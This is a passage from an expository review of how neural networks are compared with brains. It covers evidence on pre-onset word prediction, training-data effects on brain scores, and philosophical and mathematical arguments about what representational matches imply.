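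People and the network also often chose the same odd one out for different reasons. When the researchers removed one dimension at a time, the ones that most affected a choice were mostly semantic in people and visual or mixed in the network. The similarity still spanned many properties, since it took 40 network dimensions to account for 95% of what the network could explain of the human table. Two systems can evidently have a broad, moderate match and still group things for different reasons.

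The study doesn't settle how the visual system works, because people who judge similarity at leisure can draw on everything they know about animals. Mahner and colleagues leave open whether rapid object recognition is more visual. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, still had a visual bias, but a smaller one.

### Brain activity before the word

In language, the main dispute about shared regularities is whether the brain predicts words as language models do. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain listening to speech*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) write that earlier results suggest that training networks to predict words is enough to make them converge on brain-like computations.

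Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, looked for signs that the brain predicts the next word. They recorded from electrodes on the surface of the brain while people listened to a podcast, and lined up the recordings with the start of each word. An encoding model then used the list of numbers for each word to predict brain activity at many moments before and after it began. The model's predictions were better than chance as early as two seconds before the word, and were better for words that were easy to guess from the context. Goldstein and colleagues inferred that listeners activate a representation of the next word in advance, as a language model does in its own way.

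Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, disputed the more general claim that language models match the brain because both predict. In their analyses, a feature set's ability to predict future words was neither the only nor the best explanation of its brain score. Within a language model, the representations that best predicted future words were worse models of the brain than others. They proposed that language models capture a wide variety of linguistic properties, some of which the brain also responds to. On this account, predicting words is one way to discover such properties, and the brain may have learned them another way.

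That argument did not explain the activity before the word. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, offer an explanation that requires no prediction by the listener. When the target word is "Holmes", the brain half a second earlier is often responding to "Sherlock". A regression can learn that a certain kind of activity comes before "Holmes", even though that activity is only the response to "Sherlock".

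The size of this effect is easy to work out if each word has a single number, all relationships are linear, and the brain responds only to the current word. Let ρ be the correlation between the numbers for neighbouring words, and r the correlation between a word's number and the brain's response to that word. The correlation between the next word's number and the present brain response is then

ρ × r

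With ρ = 0.4 and r = 0.15, the correlation is 0.06. Words that are easy to guess tend to be closely tied to the words before them. If ρ rises to 0.6 for these words, the correlation rises to 0.09. Both of Goldstein and colleagues' findings would therefore appear even if the brain predicted nothing.

### Recordings that cannot predict

Schönmann and colleagues first reproduced the findings in MEG. In their main dataset, three people each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories, about 86,000 words in all. The researchers represented the words with GPT-2 features, fixed GloVe vectors, or lists of 300 random numbers that served only as labels. All three predicted brain activity before the word began. GPT-2 did best, but the random labels did remarkably well. For easily guessed words, prediction before the word was 17%, 25% and 46% better in the three participants, over somewhat different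 time windows.

Next, the researchers ran the same analysis without the brain recordings. They used the vector of the current word to predict the fixed vectors of earlier words in one test and the sound of the earlier speech in another, measured as its overall loudness and the energy in eight frequency bands. The earlier sound was predictable from the current word, and more so when that word was easy to guess, even though a sound recording can't anticipate anything. The results were the same for the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used.

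Goldstein and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. In one control, they used random labels and left out every word pair that occurred more than once, so that the regression could not rely on repeated pairs such as "Sherlock Holmes". In another, they removed the information that each word's features shared with those of neighbouring words. The effect remained in both controls, and they took this as evidence for prediction in the brain.

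However, the effect also survives both controls in the sound recordings. Schönmann and colleagues applied a more general form of the second control, using a regression to subtract from each word's vector everything that the previous word's vector could linearly predict. The subtraction worked, in that later words' vectors no longer predicted those of earlier words, but they still predicted the earlier sounds. This is because correcting the vectors doesn't remove the dependencies in the signal being predicted. The corrected vector for "Holmes" still identifies the word, and the recording still contains the sound of "Sherlock" just before it, so the regression that predicts the sound can learn the connection again.

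A further dataset of 27 people supports this account. Brain activity before each word was again predictable, but easily guessed words had no advantage in either the brain recordings or the sound. These participants had heard computer-generated speech designed to reduce the blending of neighbouring sounds. Each also supplied less than a tenth as much data, which could also explain the missing advantage. Schönmann and colleagues favour the explanation based on the speech because the brain results matched the acoustic ones.

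### Objections and replies

A reviewer of the paper asked why tracking the dependencies in language should differ from prediction, given that people are statistical learners. Schönmann and colleagues replied that a spectrogram, a picture of the frequencies in a sound, contains the dependencies without predicting anything. Their reply shows that this kind of encoding score cannot distinguish a listener who predicts from one who only responds to each word, but it does not show which kind of listener people are.

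Another reviewer asked whether any effect of prediction remains once stimulus dependencies are accounted for. Schönmann and colleagues don't think this method can answer that. They propose that activity before a word should count as evidence of prediction only if it is more predictable than a passive control such as the sound. Their MEG data didn't meet this benchmark. The benchmark is hard for MEG data to meet, though, because the recordings contain far more noise than a clean sound file, and that noise might hide a real predictive signal. The researchers suggest that less noisy electrode recordings might meet it.

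Azizpour and colleagues, who had earlier found the same pre-onset effect in MEG, tested another consequence of the prediction account in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*. If the brain activates the next word in advance, its activity pattern before the word should resemble the pattern while the person hears it. They found no stable overlap between the two. A reviewer of the paper noted that this counts against one strong hypothesis, that the brain uses the same code before the word as during it. The brain might instead predict in a different format, such as a probability distribution over possible meanings.

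Responses after a word still provide evidence for prediction. Unexpected words take longer to read, and they change brain responses. Schönmann and colleagues say they do not dispute the role of prediction in comprehension. But the inference to prediction from activity before a word has failed, though not everyone has given it up. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, published in November 2025, still lists next-word prediction before word onset among the principles with neural correlates. In a commentary on the new results, Antonello (2026), in *Language Models*, calls the rival pathway a "mirage" and asks for causal experiments to supplement encoding models. Antonello is not a neutral observer, having argued alongside Huth against the prediction account.

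### Changing what the network learned

If scores reflect regularities that a network has learned, they should depend on its training data. Four recent studies provide evidence on this, and their results are not entirely consistent.

Parra compared text-trained transformers with three transformers trained on protein sequences. All these models had learned to fill in hidden items, so the main intended difference was their training data. The brain data came from six people reading 243 sentences. The protein models scored at most 0.03 relative to the noise ceiling, while the weakest text model scored 0.23.

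The size of the gap is less informative than it looks because a protein model's vocabulary consists of amino acids, so the model may not be able to tell English words apart. If it can't, it will score badly whatever it has learned about structure. Parra also found that removing the text models' information about word order lowered their scores by up to 0.4. This drop is consistent with grammar contributing to the match, but a model trained with word order may malfunction in many ways without it.

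In *Brain Score Tracks Shared Properties of Languages*, Qu, Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) trained language models on many natural languages, the human genome, Python code and nested parentheses. They then used the models to predict fMRI responses during reading. Models trained on languages from different families had similar scores. Models trained on the genome, Python or parentheses also did reasonably well, and in some cases came close to those trained on natural languages. Qu and colleagues suggest that the score reflects structure common to many languages, but may not be sensitive enough to support claims of human-like processing.

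The two studies' results conflict for models trained on non-linguistic data. Models trained on proteins scored near zero, while models trained on genomes did reasonably well, although both are biological sequences. The absence of language from the training data can't by itself explain both results. The discrepancy might come from how each model received the sentences, or from how much simple features such as sentence length contributed to the scores. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, the comparison with code-trained transformers favoured natural language. This is closer to Parra's result, although the code-trained models could still have scored reasonably well.

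*Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compares two models that have the same architecture and size but different dominant training languages. It uses the same *Little Prince* recordings as the cross-lingual study of BERT. LLaMA-2-7B was trained on text that was about 90% English, and Baichuan2-7B on text that was roughly 55% Chinese. The table gives their scores relative to the noise ceiling, with the multilingual model XLM-R for comparison.

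| Model | English listeners | Mandarin listeners | French listeners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The reversal between the two matched models is hard to explain by properties of English or the scanners. The brain data for each language came from a different laboratory, which could raise or lower all the scores for one language but would not make one model better for English and the other better for Chinese. Training data is the obvious explanation, although the two models' training texts may also have differed in quality.

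Despite the paper's title, Guo and colleagues do find some effect of language type. Scores were lower for listeners whose language was grammatically more distant from the model's main language, even after adjusting for each language's share of the training data. Because they studied only three languages, they treat this as a pattern to test on at least ten. They also found that the XLM-R layer that best matched brain activity was layer 15 for English and French but layer 18 for Chinese. Up to about 60% of this shift disappeared once they accounted for how many pieces the model cuts a word into, which averages 2.4 for Chinese and 1.4 for English. The shift may therefore come largely from how text is split up for the model rather than from a difference in Chinese speakers.

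Qu and colleagues found that the training language had little effect, whereas Guo and colleagues found a large effect. The disagreement may be partly one of degree. Baichuan2 still reached 0.59 for English listeners and LLaMA-2 reached 0.50 for Mandarin listeners, so much of the score carries over to a language the model knows less well. Some of that score could come from structure common to languages, and some from the word labels and timing that even an untrained model supplies. The additional score from a model matched to the listeners' language is better evidence of shared linguistic regularities.

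### Abstraction and word meaning

In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) tried to identify the learned property that raises the score. They used six language models and three speech models to predict fMRI and electrode recordings. The fMRI recordings came from three people who each listened to about 20 hours of stories, and the electrode recordings came from nine people listening to a podcast.

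The layer with the highest brain score lay 40 to 70% of the way through each language model, although the last layer is always the best at predicting the next word. The researchers compared each layer's brain score with its intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent quantities are needed to describe the layer's activity. Points along a coiled wire, for example, have an intrinsic dimension of one, although the wire occupies three dimensions. Intrinsic dimension was highest in the middle layers, where simple classifiers could also extract the most information about meaning.

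Across all layers of all models, intrinsic dimension correlated with the brain score at 0.72 in fMRI and 0.43 in the electrode data. When the researchers used intrinsic dimension and next-word prediction together to explain the fMRI scores, next-word prediction no longer contributed. In the electrode data, intrinsic dimension had about four times the effect of next-word prediction. Intrinsic dimension and the brain score also rose together as one language model trained.

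High intrinsic dimension alone does not produce a high brain score. Random features with a higher intrinsic dimension than the models' best layers reached a correlation with fMRI activity of only about 0.04, while the models exceeded 0.1. Cheng and colleagues also trained one layer of a speech model directly on brain recordings. The layer's brain score, its intrinsic dimension and the amount of meaning they could decode from it all rose. They conclude that high dimension is a by-product of the rich features that language and speech models learn, and that these features produce the match with brain activity.

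This agrees with Antonello and Huth, though Antonello is an author of both papers. It weakens the idea that the brain most resembles the parts of a network most involved in prediction. It doesn't rule out a role for prediction, because a language model's middle layers acquired their features through training to predict the next word. Cheng and colleagues accept that word prediction may be one of several tasks demanding enough to produce such features.

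"Abstraction" is a broad label, and intrinsic dimension doesn't show what the features are about. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (Kolling and Toneva, 2026) used 65 named properties, such as whether a word relates to faces, motion, time or harm. Four language models rated every content word in a set of spoken stories on each property, using a short stretch of context. The researchers then compared how well these ratings and a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B predicted fMRI recordings of seven listeners.

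| Features | Share of variance explained, whole brain |
| --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.039 |
| 65 rated properties | 0.028 |
| Both together | 0.039 |

The shared part is about 0.028, or 71% of what LLaMA2-7B explains. Removing any single property reduced it by at most about 3%, and removing the 20 with the largest individual effects reduced it by 27%, so a few properties did not account for the shared part. In most of the regions tested, properties with concrete names, such as "face" and "colour", shared more with the model than those with abstract names, such as "benefit" and "duration".

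Some of the 71% could reflect word rate rather than meaning. The researchers added up the ratings of all the words within each brain image, so every property tends to rise when the speaker uses more content words. Two of the four rating models also belong to the same family as LLaMA2-7B, although the ratings agreed fairly well with human judgements.

With that reservation, the result fits Cheng and colleagues' account. The greater share for concrete properties does not contradict it, because the two papers use "abstract" differently. The sound of the word "lemon" does not reveal that lemons are yellow, so even a concrete property such as colour requires a listener or a model to go beyond the surface. Qu and colleagues' model trained on nested parentheses is harder to reconcile with the account, because it had no word meanings to learn. If it scores reasonably well, a reasonable score does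 not require rich meaning, and only the margin above such a model can be evidence of rich meaning.

### Is a shared regularity a functional similarity?

Shared input can explain high RSA scores between systems that use different features, brain activity that seems to anticipate words, and some of the carry-over between languages. It can't easily explain why the ranking of Baichuan2 and LLaMA-2 reverses when the listeners change. Both models processed the same stories that each group of listeners heard, so the regularities in the input were identical, and the difference must lie in what each model had learned to extract from them.

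A network and a brain that have both learned to extract the same regularity have a modest functional similarity. For example, the link between the sound of "lemon" and the fruit is arbitrary, so any system that treats "lemon" and "lime" as alike must have learned something about how people use these words. A network and a listener that both do this share part of a functional role, because they take in a word and classify it similarly. A sound recording does not share this role, even though it contains all the dependencies between words.

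Even this modest claim depends on two conditions. First, the model and the brain must reflect the same regularity, rather than two that usually occur together. Testing this requires stimuli that separate the two, as the grapefruit and the chilli did in the vision example. For language, these could be sentences in which an expected word is missing, or in which similar words have different grammatical roles. Second, the brain must have derived the regularity itself, since activity that only follows the sound will share whatever structure the sound has.

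The claim would still apply mainly to whole systems, because most of a language model's layers may represent the similarity between lemons and limes, and brain areas for language, memory and taste could all respond to it. A listener may also need this similarity to follow a recipe, while the network uses it to predict the next word.

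## Arguments and theorems about what a match implies

If a layer's score survives every control described so far, the similarity between its responses and the brain region's has no trivial explanation. The two may still work differently, and more recordings of the same kind might never reveal the difference. Philosophers have therefore examined whether responding alike implies working alike, and theorists have tried to prove how differently a network could do the same job.

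### "If it correlates, it does what humans do"

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, write out an argument that they find, often only implied, in research comparing networks with brains:

1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, it does what humans do.
2. This model correlates with the data.
3. Therefore, this model does what humans do.

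The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is an ordinary measurement, so whether the argument is sound depends on the first. Guest and Martin argue that nobody really believes the first premise.

Their evidence is the way researchers react when a model fails. Premise 1 implies that a model that does not do what humans do will not correlate with human data. But image-recognition networks fail in ways people don't. For example, a network may label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change to the image too slight for a person to notice. By premise 1, such a network should not correlate with human data, yet it does. Researchers usually conclude that the network needs different training or an extra mechanism, rather than withdrawing the correlation or discarding the network. In effect they have given up premise 1, though they may rely on it again when the next model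 scores well.

Guest and Martin find it plausible that if a model does what humans do, it will correlate with human data, but they don't find the converse plausible. Given only this premise, a high correlation doesn't prove that the model does what humans do. Concluding that it does would be affirming the consequent, like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet, when someone may have washed the street.

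For brains and networks, the alternative explanation comes from multiple realizability, the principle that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Guest and Martin give the example of two clocks that look identical and show the same time, but one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Studying the chip won't teach you how the clockwork works, and you can't infer that the digital clock needs winding from the fact that the other one does.

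The example compares only the clocks' behaviour, whereas brain scores also compare activity inside the two systems. But opening the clocks might not help much. The clockwork has a wheel that turns once an hour, and the chip keeps a count of the minutes. The wheel's position and the chip's count would predict each other almost perfectly, because anything that keeps time must contain something that tracks the minutes.

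### Odds instead of proof

One could reply that a high score is evidence of a shared role even if it doesn't prove one, since scientists rarely deduce theories from measurements. Guest and Martin partly agree. They don't recommend applying deductive rules to inductive problems, and they note that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. But such an inference requires good explanations to choose from, and they suspect the field may not have any yet.

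They also borrow an example from the philosopher John Norton. If one sample of a chemical element melts at a certain temperature, we can infer that other samples will too. The same inference fails for wax, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. The two inferences have the same form, so only facts about elements and waxes explain why the first works and the second doesn't.

The same point applies to probabilities. By Bayes' rule,

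odds after the score = odds before × (chance of the score if the roles match ÷ chance of the score if they differ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a component scores this high 90% of the time if its role matches the brain region's and 60% of the time if it doesn't. The score then favours a match by only 1.5 to 1, so a researcher who initially gave a match a 20% chance should raise that to 27%. If components with different roles scored this high only 10% of the time, the score would favour a match by 9 to 1, and the researcher should go from 20% to 69%.

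Most of the disagreement is therefore about the 60%, since raising the 90% to 100% would only lift the ratio from 1.5 to 1.67. Collecting more scores helps less than it seems to, because a component that scores high on one dataset for the wrong reason will probably score high on the next for the same reason.

Guest and Martin hold that probabilistic arguments face the same constraint as deductive ones, since their premises also have to be true of the world. The 60% has to be estimated, and the similar scores of different vision networks suggest that it is often high. When networks trained to name objects, match captions and estimate depth all fit V4 about equally well, a good fit is clearly common among networks that learned different things. A theory of how many ways there are to do a task would also help to estimate the figure.

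### What a model needs in order to explain

*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) explains that philosophers call a model phenomenal when it describes and predicts a phenomenon without identifying what produces it. A tide table, for example, predicts the time of high water to the minute, but nothing in it corresponds to the moon.

In 2011 David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a requirement for explanatory models in neuroscience, known as model-to-mechanism mapping or 3M. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes both parts of it in full. First, the model's variables must correspond to components, activities, properties or organizational features of the mechanism being modeled. Second, the dependencies among those variables must correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components.

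A brain score is mainly relevant to the first part, because it pairs variables in the network with recorded activity. The second part concerns how changing one component affects another. The program determines these effects in the network, but finding out what they are in the brain requires an intervention or strong assumptions.

A strict reading of the first part would exclude almost every deep network, since their units don't correspond to particular neurons. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) therefore proposes an extension called 3M++. The modeller first chooses a level of description that is abstract but still detailed enough for the model to take in a picture and produce a response. The modeller then maps the model onto the brain by the same principles neuroscientists use to map one brain onto another.

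Kieval gives the form of mapping that Cao and Yamins have in mind. No neuron in one monkey has an exact twin in another, so neuroscientists look for a weighted sum:

n_i(x) = Σ_j a_ij s_j(x)

where n_i(x) is the response of neuron i in the first monkey to stimulus x, s_j(x) is the response of neuron j in the second, and the weights a_ij stay the same for all stimuli. If this is good enough to match the same area in two monkeys, Cao and Yamins see no reason to demand more of a network. They conclude that certain neural networks are good examples of mechanistic models.

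It is fair to require a network to match a monkey's brain no more closely than another monkey's brain does. But neuroscientists already know that two monkeys share cell types, a wiring plan and ancestry, so they expect the mechanisms in their visual areas to be alike and need a weighted sum only to line them up. When they compare a monkey with a network, they have to use the same weighted sum as evidence that the mechanisms are alike. In Norton's terms, monkeys are more like samples of an element, while systems that recognize objects may be more like waxes, which vary in composition.

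Guest and Martin add that a claimed mechanism has to be specific. Deep networks and the brain both transform their input nonlinearly, but this doesn't explain what the brain computes or how.

### Can RSA reveal mechanisms?

RSA seems even further from satisfying 3M than regression, because it discards the individual units and keeps only the distances between patterns. Kieval accepts this and defends an indirect route from RSA to mechanisms through "causal patterns", regularities that people can reliably pick out and use to make predictions. Someone watching two chess programs play could in principle predict the next screen from the pixels and the programs' code, but recognizing the knights and rooks makes prediction far easier with little loss of accuracy. Kieval compares the clusters in an RDM to the chess pieces. On this view, if a network and a brain region form the same clusters, they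 share a causal pattern, and researchers can experiment on the network to learn about the region.

In 2000 Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell trained small networks to classify colours, giving them different numbers of hidden units and different input codes. The distances between activity patterns still correlated highly across networks. Kieval explains such results by arguing that systems with similar tasks tend to develop similar patterns, because only certain mechanisms can perform a given function.

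Kieval also describes a strong use of RSA, an fMRI study by Martin and colleagues (2018). The researchers used people's answers to questions about objects to build one RDM for appearance and another for meaning. A hairdryer, for example, looks like a gun but is closer in meaning to a hairbrush. The two RDMs were not significantly correlated, and activity in perirhinal cortex, in the temporal lobe, matched both. Because the design separated appearance from meaning, the result is good evidence that the region carries both kinds of information.

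Grujičić objects that matching clusters don't establish that a network and the brain share a causal pattern linking the stimulus to the mechanism. Networks often recognize objects by texture where people use shape, yet the RDMs of such networks can resemble that of human IT cortex. An experimenter who altered textures and watched the network's response would learn little about the brain.

Grujičić's main argument is that correlation distance and Euclidean distance correspond to different mechanisms. Correlation distance ignores the overall strength of a response, while Euclidean distance includes it. Suppose a later brain area tells animals from tools partly by how strongly the whole population responds. Correlation distance then leaves out information the brain uses. If the later area uses only the relative pattern, Euclidean distance includes something irrelevant. Researchers seldom check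 which mechanism matters for recognizing objects.

The choice of distance measure can determine whether an analysis distinguishes between two hypotheses. Ramírez and colleagues (2014) scanned the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, while people viewed faces turned to five angles, from one profile to the other. They tested whether each neuron responds most strongly to a single view or responds alike to mirror-image views, such as a face turned 45 degrees left and one turned 45 degrees right. The single-view hypothesis explained the data better with correlation distance, but the two hypotheses were indistinguishable with Euclidean distance. The hypotheses come from rival theories of how people recognize faces, so the choice of measure affected the evidence for those theories.

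In this example, though, one measure yielded a conclusion and the other yielded none, so the two didn't support opposite conclusions. Researchers also currently have no way to decide between the measures, but Grujičić proposes one. They could give several networks unusual pictures, such as silhouettes, and see which measure best predicts which networks make the same mistakes. Intervening on the neural activity itself would be a better test.

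Bo and colleagues (2024) made a related comparison and found that RSA and CKA tracked behaviour better than ridge regression did. In a 2026 paper, Dan Yamins and Aran Nayebi reply that many of the networks had random filters and performed poorly. They expect regression to do better among networks that perform well on a hard task, but have not yet tested this.

### The same function with a different geometry

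Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, examined the range of possible mechanisms in a network simple enough to solve completely. It has one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps:

h = W₁x
y = W₂h

where x is the input, h the hidden activity, y the output, and W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. Now take any table Q that has an inverse, replace W₁ with QW₁ and replace W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output becomes W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x, which equals W₂W₁x, so it hasn't changed for any input. The hidden activity has changed from h to Qh. If Q is a rotation, Euclidean RSA will not notice, but most choices of Q alter the distances between patterns.

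Braun and colleagues derived equations for all the optimal solutions to a task of this kind. In one example, a network had to place items in a hierarchy of categories. The researchers chose weights that solved the task perfectly but made the items' hidden patterns form the shape of an elephant when plotted as points. The similarities between patterns reflected the drawing rather than the hierarchy. Two networks can also have identical hidden layers but different functions, because W₂ can change without altering the hidden layer.

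The researchers then let the weights of several networks change at random without affecting the output, and compared the hidden layers. How well one layer predicted another by regression depended mostly on the type of solution and only slightly on whether the networks performed the same function. RSA scores involving the more flexible solution types fluctuated unpredictably, even between networks with the same function.

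In two special types of solution, the task does determine the geometry. One type has the smallest possible weights, and the other has the smallest combination of hidden activity and output weights. In both, the training data fully determine the similarity matrix. Braun and colleagues asked what might push a network or a brain towards such solutions. Performing well on new data doesn't require them, and neither does resistance to noisy inputs, but resistance to noise in the weights does. Under that kind of noise, the expected error grows with

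‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X contains all the inputs and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Take two inputs of size 1, presented one at a time, and two hidden units that pass them on unchanged. The sum is 2 + 2 = 4. If the second unit's incoming weight is ten times larger and its outgoing weight ten times smaller, the output is the same but the sum is about 102.

Synapses are noisy, so the brain may have a reason to avoid wasteful solutions, and training methods that favour small weights also discourage them in networks. This makes a match in geometry more meaningful than it seems from the elephant example, but the match reflects a shared pressure for robustness as well as a shared task. The two special types also have different similarity matrices, so even two robust networks with the same function can get an imperfect RSA score.

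*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes two codes, neither of which is wasteful. In each, four neurons represent a direction on a circle. Each neuron responds most strongly to its preferred direction, less to directions on either side, and not at all to directions 90 degrees or more away. The preferred directions are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees in code 1, and 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees in code 2.

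| Stimulus | Code 1 | Code 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0, 0, 0.71 |
| 90° | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 |
| 180° | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.71, 0.71, 0 |
| 270° | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.71, 0.71 |

The two codes differ only in the position of the first neuron, and a linear readout can recover the direction perfectly from either. Yet in code 1 all four stimuli are equally dissimilar, while in code 2 neighbouring directions share an active neuron and are more alike than opposite ones. A researcher comparing the similarity matrices would therefore think that only code 2 reflects the order of directions around the circle.

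With more neurons the problem shrinks. For n neurons with equally broad responses, where n is a multiple of four, the similarity of two directions 90 degrees apart can vary by

(2/n) tan(π/n)

This is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. But training can bring the problem back. In some of Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth's larger networks, random fluctuations during training led many neurons to prefer the same four directions. In others, a penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons. The preferred directions then drifted as training continued, and the similarity matrix drifted with them while the function stayed the same. The researchers also found varying matrices in networks trained on rotated copies of a handwritten Japanese character.

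### Why hard tasks might force a match

The strongest argument that matches are meaningful comes from *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026), which turns an informal idea of Cao and Yamins into theorems. The idea is that the harder the task, the fewer ways a network of a given size can solve it, so any two networks that succeed are more likely to be alike.

They distinguish two kinds of alignment between a layer of network A and a layer of network B. Weak alignment means that an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant, converts A's activity into B's without losing information:

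z_B(x) = T z_A(x) + a for every stimulus x

where z_A(x) and z_B(x) are the lists of values in the two layers, T is a table of weights and a is a list of constants. This is an exact version of what an encoding model looks for. Strong alignment means that each unit in A has its own partner in B, whose value is the same up to rescaling.

A rotation preserves weak alignment but destroys strong alignment, which is why a regression can't distinguish a system from its rotated copy. Yamins and Nayebi show that the next layer often can. In many networks, each unit sums its inputs to get a value t and outputs max(0, t), which replaces negative values with zero. This bends the unit's response at a point that depends on what that unit sums.

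For example, suppose layer A has two units with values p and q, and layer B has two units with values 0.71(p − q) and 0.71(p + q). The layers are weakly aligned. The table shows the units' outputs for three stimuli, after each unit's nonlinear function is applied.

| p, q | A passes on | B passes on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1.41, 2.83 |
| 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 2.83 |
| 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 0, 2.83 |

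In A, the middle stimulus lies halfway between the other two. Affine maps send midpoints to midpoints, so if one converted what A passes on into what B passes on, B's first unit would pass on 0.71 for the middle stimulus. It passes on 0, so no such map exists. The mismatch also appears in B's next layer if that layer uses the first unit. If two networks are weakly aligned both before and after the bends, their bends must be in the same places, so their units must match.

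This applies only to units whose bends make a difference to the next layer. Let d be the number of units in A's layer, and let m be the smallest number of such units with which any network of the same general design could perform the task. If A performs the task and is exactly weakly aligned with B at two adjacent layers, then

share of A's units with a partner in B ≥ m / d

If the task requires 60 units and the layer has 100, at least 60% of the layer's units have a partner. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by m, the number of units it requires, so the guarantee is stronger for harder tasks. They also proved a version for approximate alignment, in which the guaranteed share falls as the errors in the two layers grow.

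The theorem assumes weak alignment at two layers without explaining how it arose. A second result, called zippering, assumes weak alignment only at the final layer. If no earlier layer contains redundant units, the two networks' units then match at every earlier layer too, except for combinations of weights that have zero probability when weights are spread evenly over all possibilities. The proof works backwards from the final layer, because a mismatch in any earlier layer would carry forward and prevent the final layers from aligning.

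The theorems don't contradict the examples in which function and geometry dissociate. A linear network has no bends, so its function doesn't determine its individual units. In the four-neuron codes, opposite neurons cancel each other's bends when a readout recovers the stimulus, because max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t. Reproducing a direction therefore doesn't determine the individual neurons either. Even where the theorems do apply, RSA can miss the match. If B contains ten copies of one of A's units and one copy of every other, its distances between patterns may differ greatly from A's. Yamins and Nayebi propose removing such redundancy before computing RSA scores.

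### Do brains meet the conditions?

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. This conclusion applies to a published brain score only under conditions that nobody has verified for a brain.

The theorems require close alignment, and small errors can quickly use up the guarantee. In the approximate version of zippering, an error at the final layer may grow by a factor L at each step back. If L is the same at every step, then k layers earlier

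share of matched units ≥ 1 − e² L²ᵏ / ((1 − θ)² d)

where e is the final error and θ is how closely two units must agree to count as a match. With the invented values e = 0.1, L = 2, θ = 0.9 and d = 100, the guaranteed share is 96% one layer back, 84% two layers back and 36% three layers back. Four layers back, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing. The units might still match, but the theorem would no longer be the reason to think so. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the constants for any real architecture.

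Actual brain scores fall far short of an exact match. Even the best network in the study by Höfling and colleagues left most of the variance in V1 unexplained. Noise accounts for some of this error, but nobody knows whether the rest is small enough. An fMRI voxel also averages over too many neurons to show whether single units match. The theorems are also about values before the bend, whereas a neuron's firing rate is more like the value after it. In a study by Thobani and colleagues (2025), image networks trained from different random weights were close to linearly aligned before each bend and much less so after it.

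The brain may also have a different task from the network. Vision guides reaching and walking as well as naming objects, and people listen to stories for reasons other than guessing the next word. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that networks trained on different tasks in the same world resemble each other much less than networks trained on the same task. As for difficulty, nobody has measured m for a brain area or a large network. Because language models keep improving as they get larger, Yamins and Nayebi suspect that m is often a substantial part of d. They suggest checking this by removing units or retraining with narrower layers. The improvement shows that extra capacity is useful, but it doesn't show that any particular layer needs most of its units.

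The zippering theorem also excludes redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favoured brains without such units because they waste energy. However, in the mouse recordings that Bertram and colleagues analysed, a small fraction of the neurons was enough for a near-maximal similarity score, which suggests some redundancy. The remaining neurons may still do something that the scores don't measure.

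The two systems must also share a general design, though they can differ in width and depth. The main proofs cover networks that alternate weighted sums with one of two standard nonlinear functions. Visual cortex has many feedback connections, and Yamins and Nayebi expect the core ideas to carry over to networks with feedback, but this expectation is weaker support than a proof.

### Single units in language models

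Transformers need separate treatment because their parts behave differently. In each layer, attention heads and separate units with bends compute updates, which the layer adds to a running list of numbers for each word, known as the residual stream. Yamins and Nayebi find that their theorems extend to the units with bends and, in a modified form, to attention heads. Two transformers that meet the theorems' conditions should therefore have matching heads, except for coordinate changes inside a head that don't affect its output. This gives no reason to expect a matching part in the cortex, which isn't known to contain attention heads.

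The theory predicts only weak alignment for the residual stream. BERT, for example, applies no nonlinearity to the stream's 768 numbers individually, so later layers could in principle use a rotated version equally well.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested whether individual numbers in the residual stream nevertheless match across systems. They used 12 language models from six families and fMRI recordings of nine people reading 627 sentences, the same passage data that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. For each voxel, they found the single unit whose activity correlated best with it on some passages, then measured the correlation on other passages. They repeated this after rotating the model's activity at random, which mixes all the units together. If the original units were arbitrary, rotation would make no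 difference.

| Comparison | Original units (r) | After random rotation (r) | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain, experiment 2 | 0.065 | 0.054 | 17% |
| Brain, experiment 3 | 0.071 | 0.052 | 27% |
| Other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 | 8% |

All 12 models scored lower after rotation in both brain experiments. Models also matched each other better with their original units, and this advantage grew during training. The units are therefore not arbitrary. But when the researchers searched for the rotation that matched best, it outperformed the original units in every comparison, so they call the units "partially canonical".

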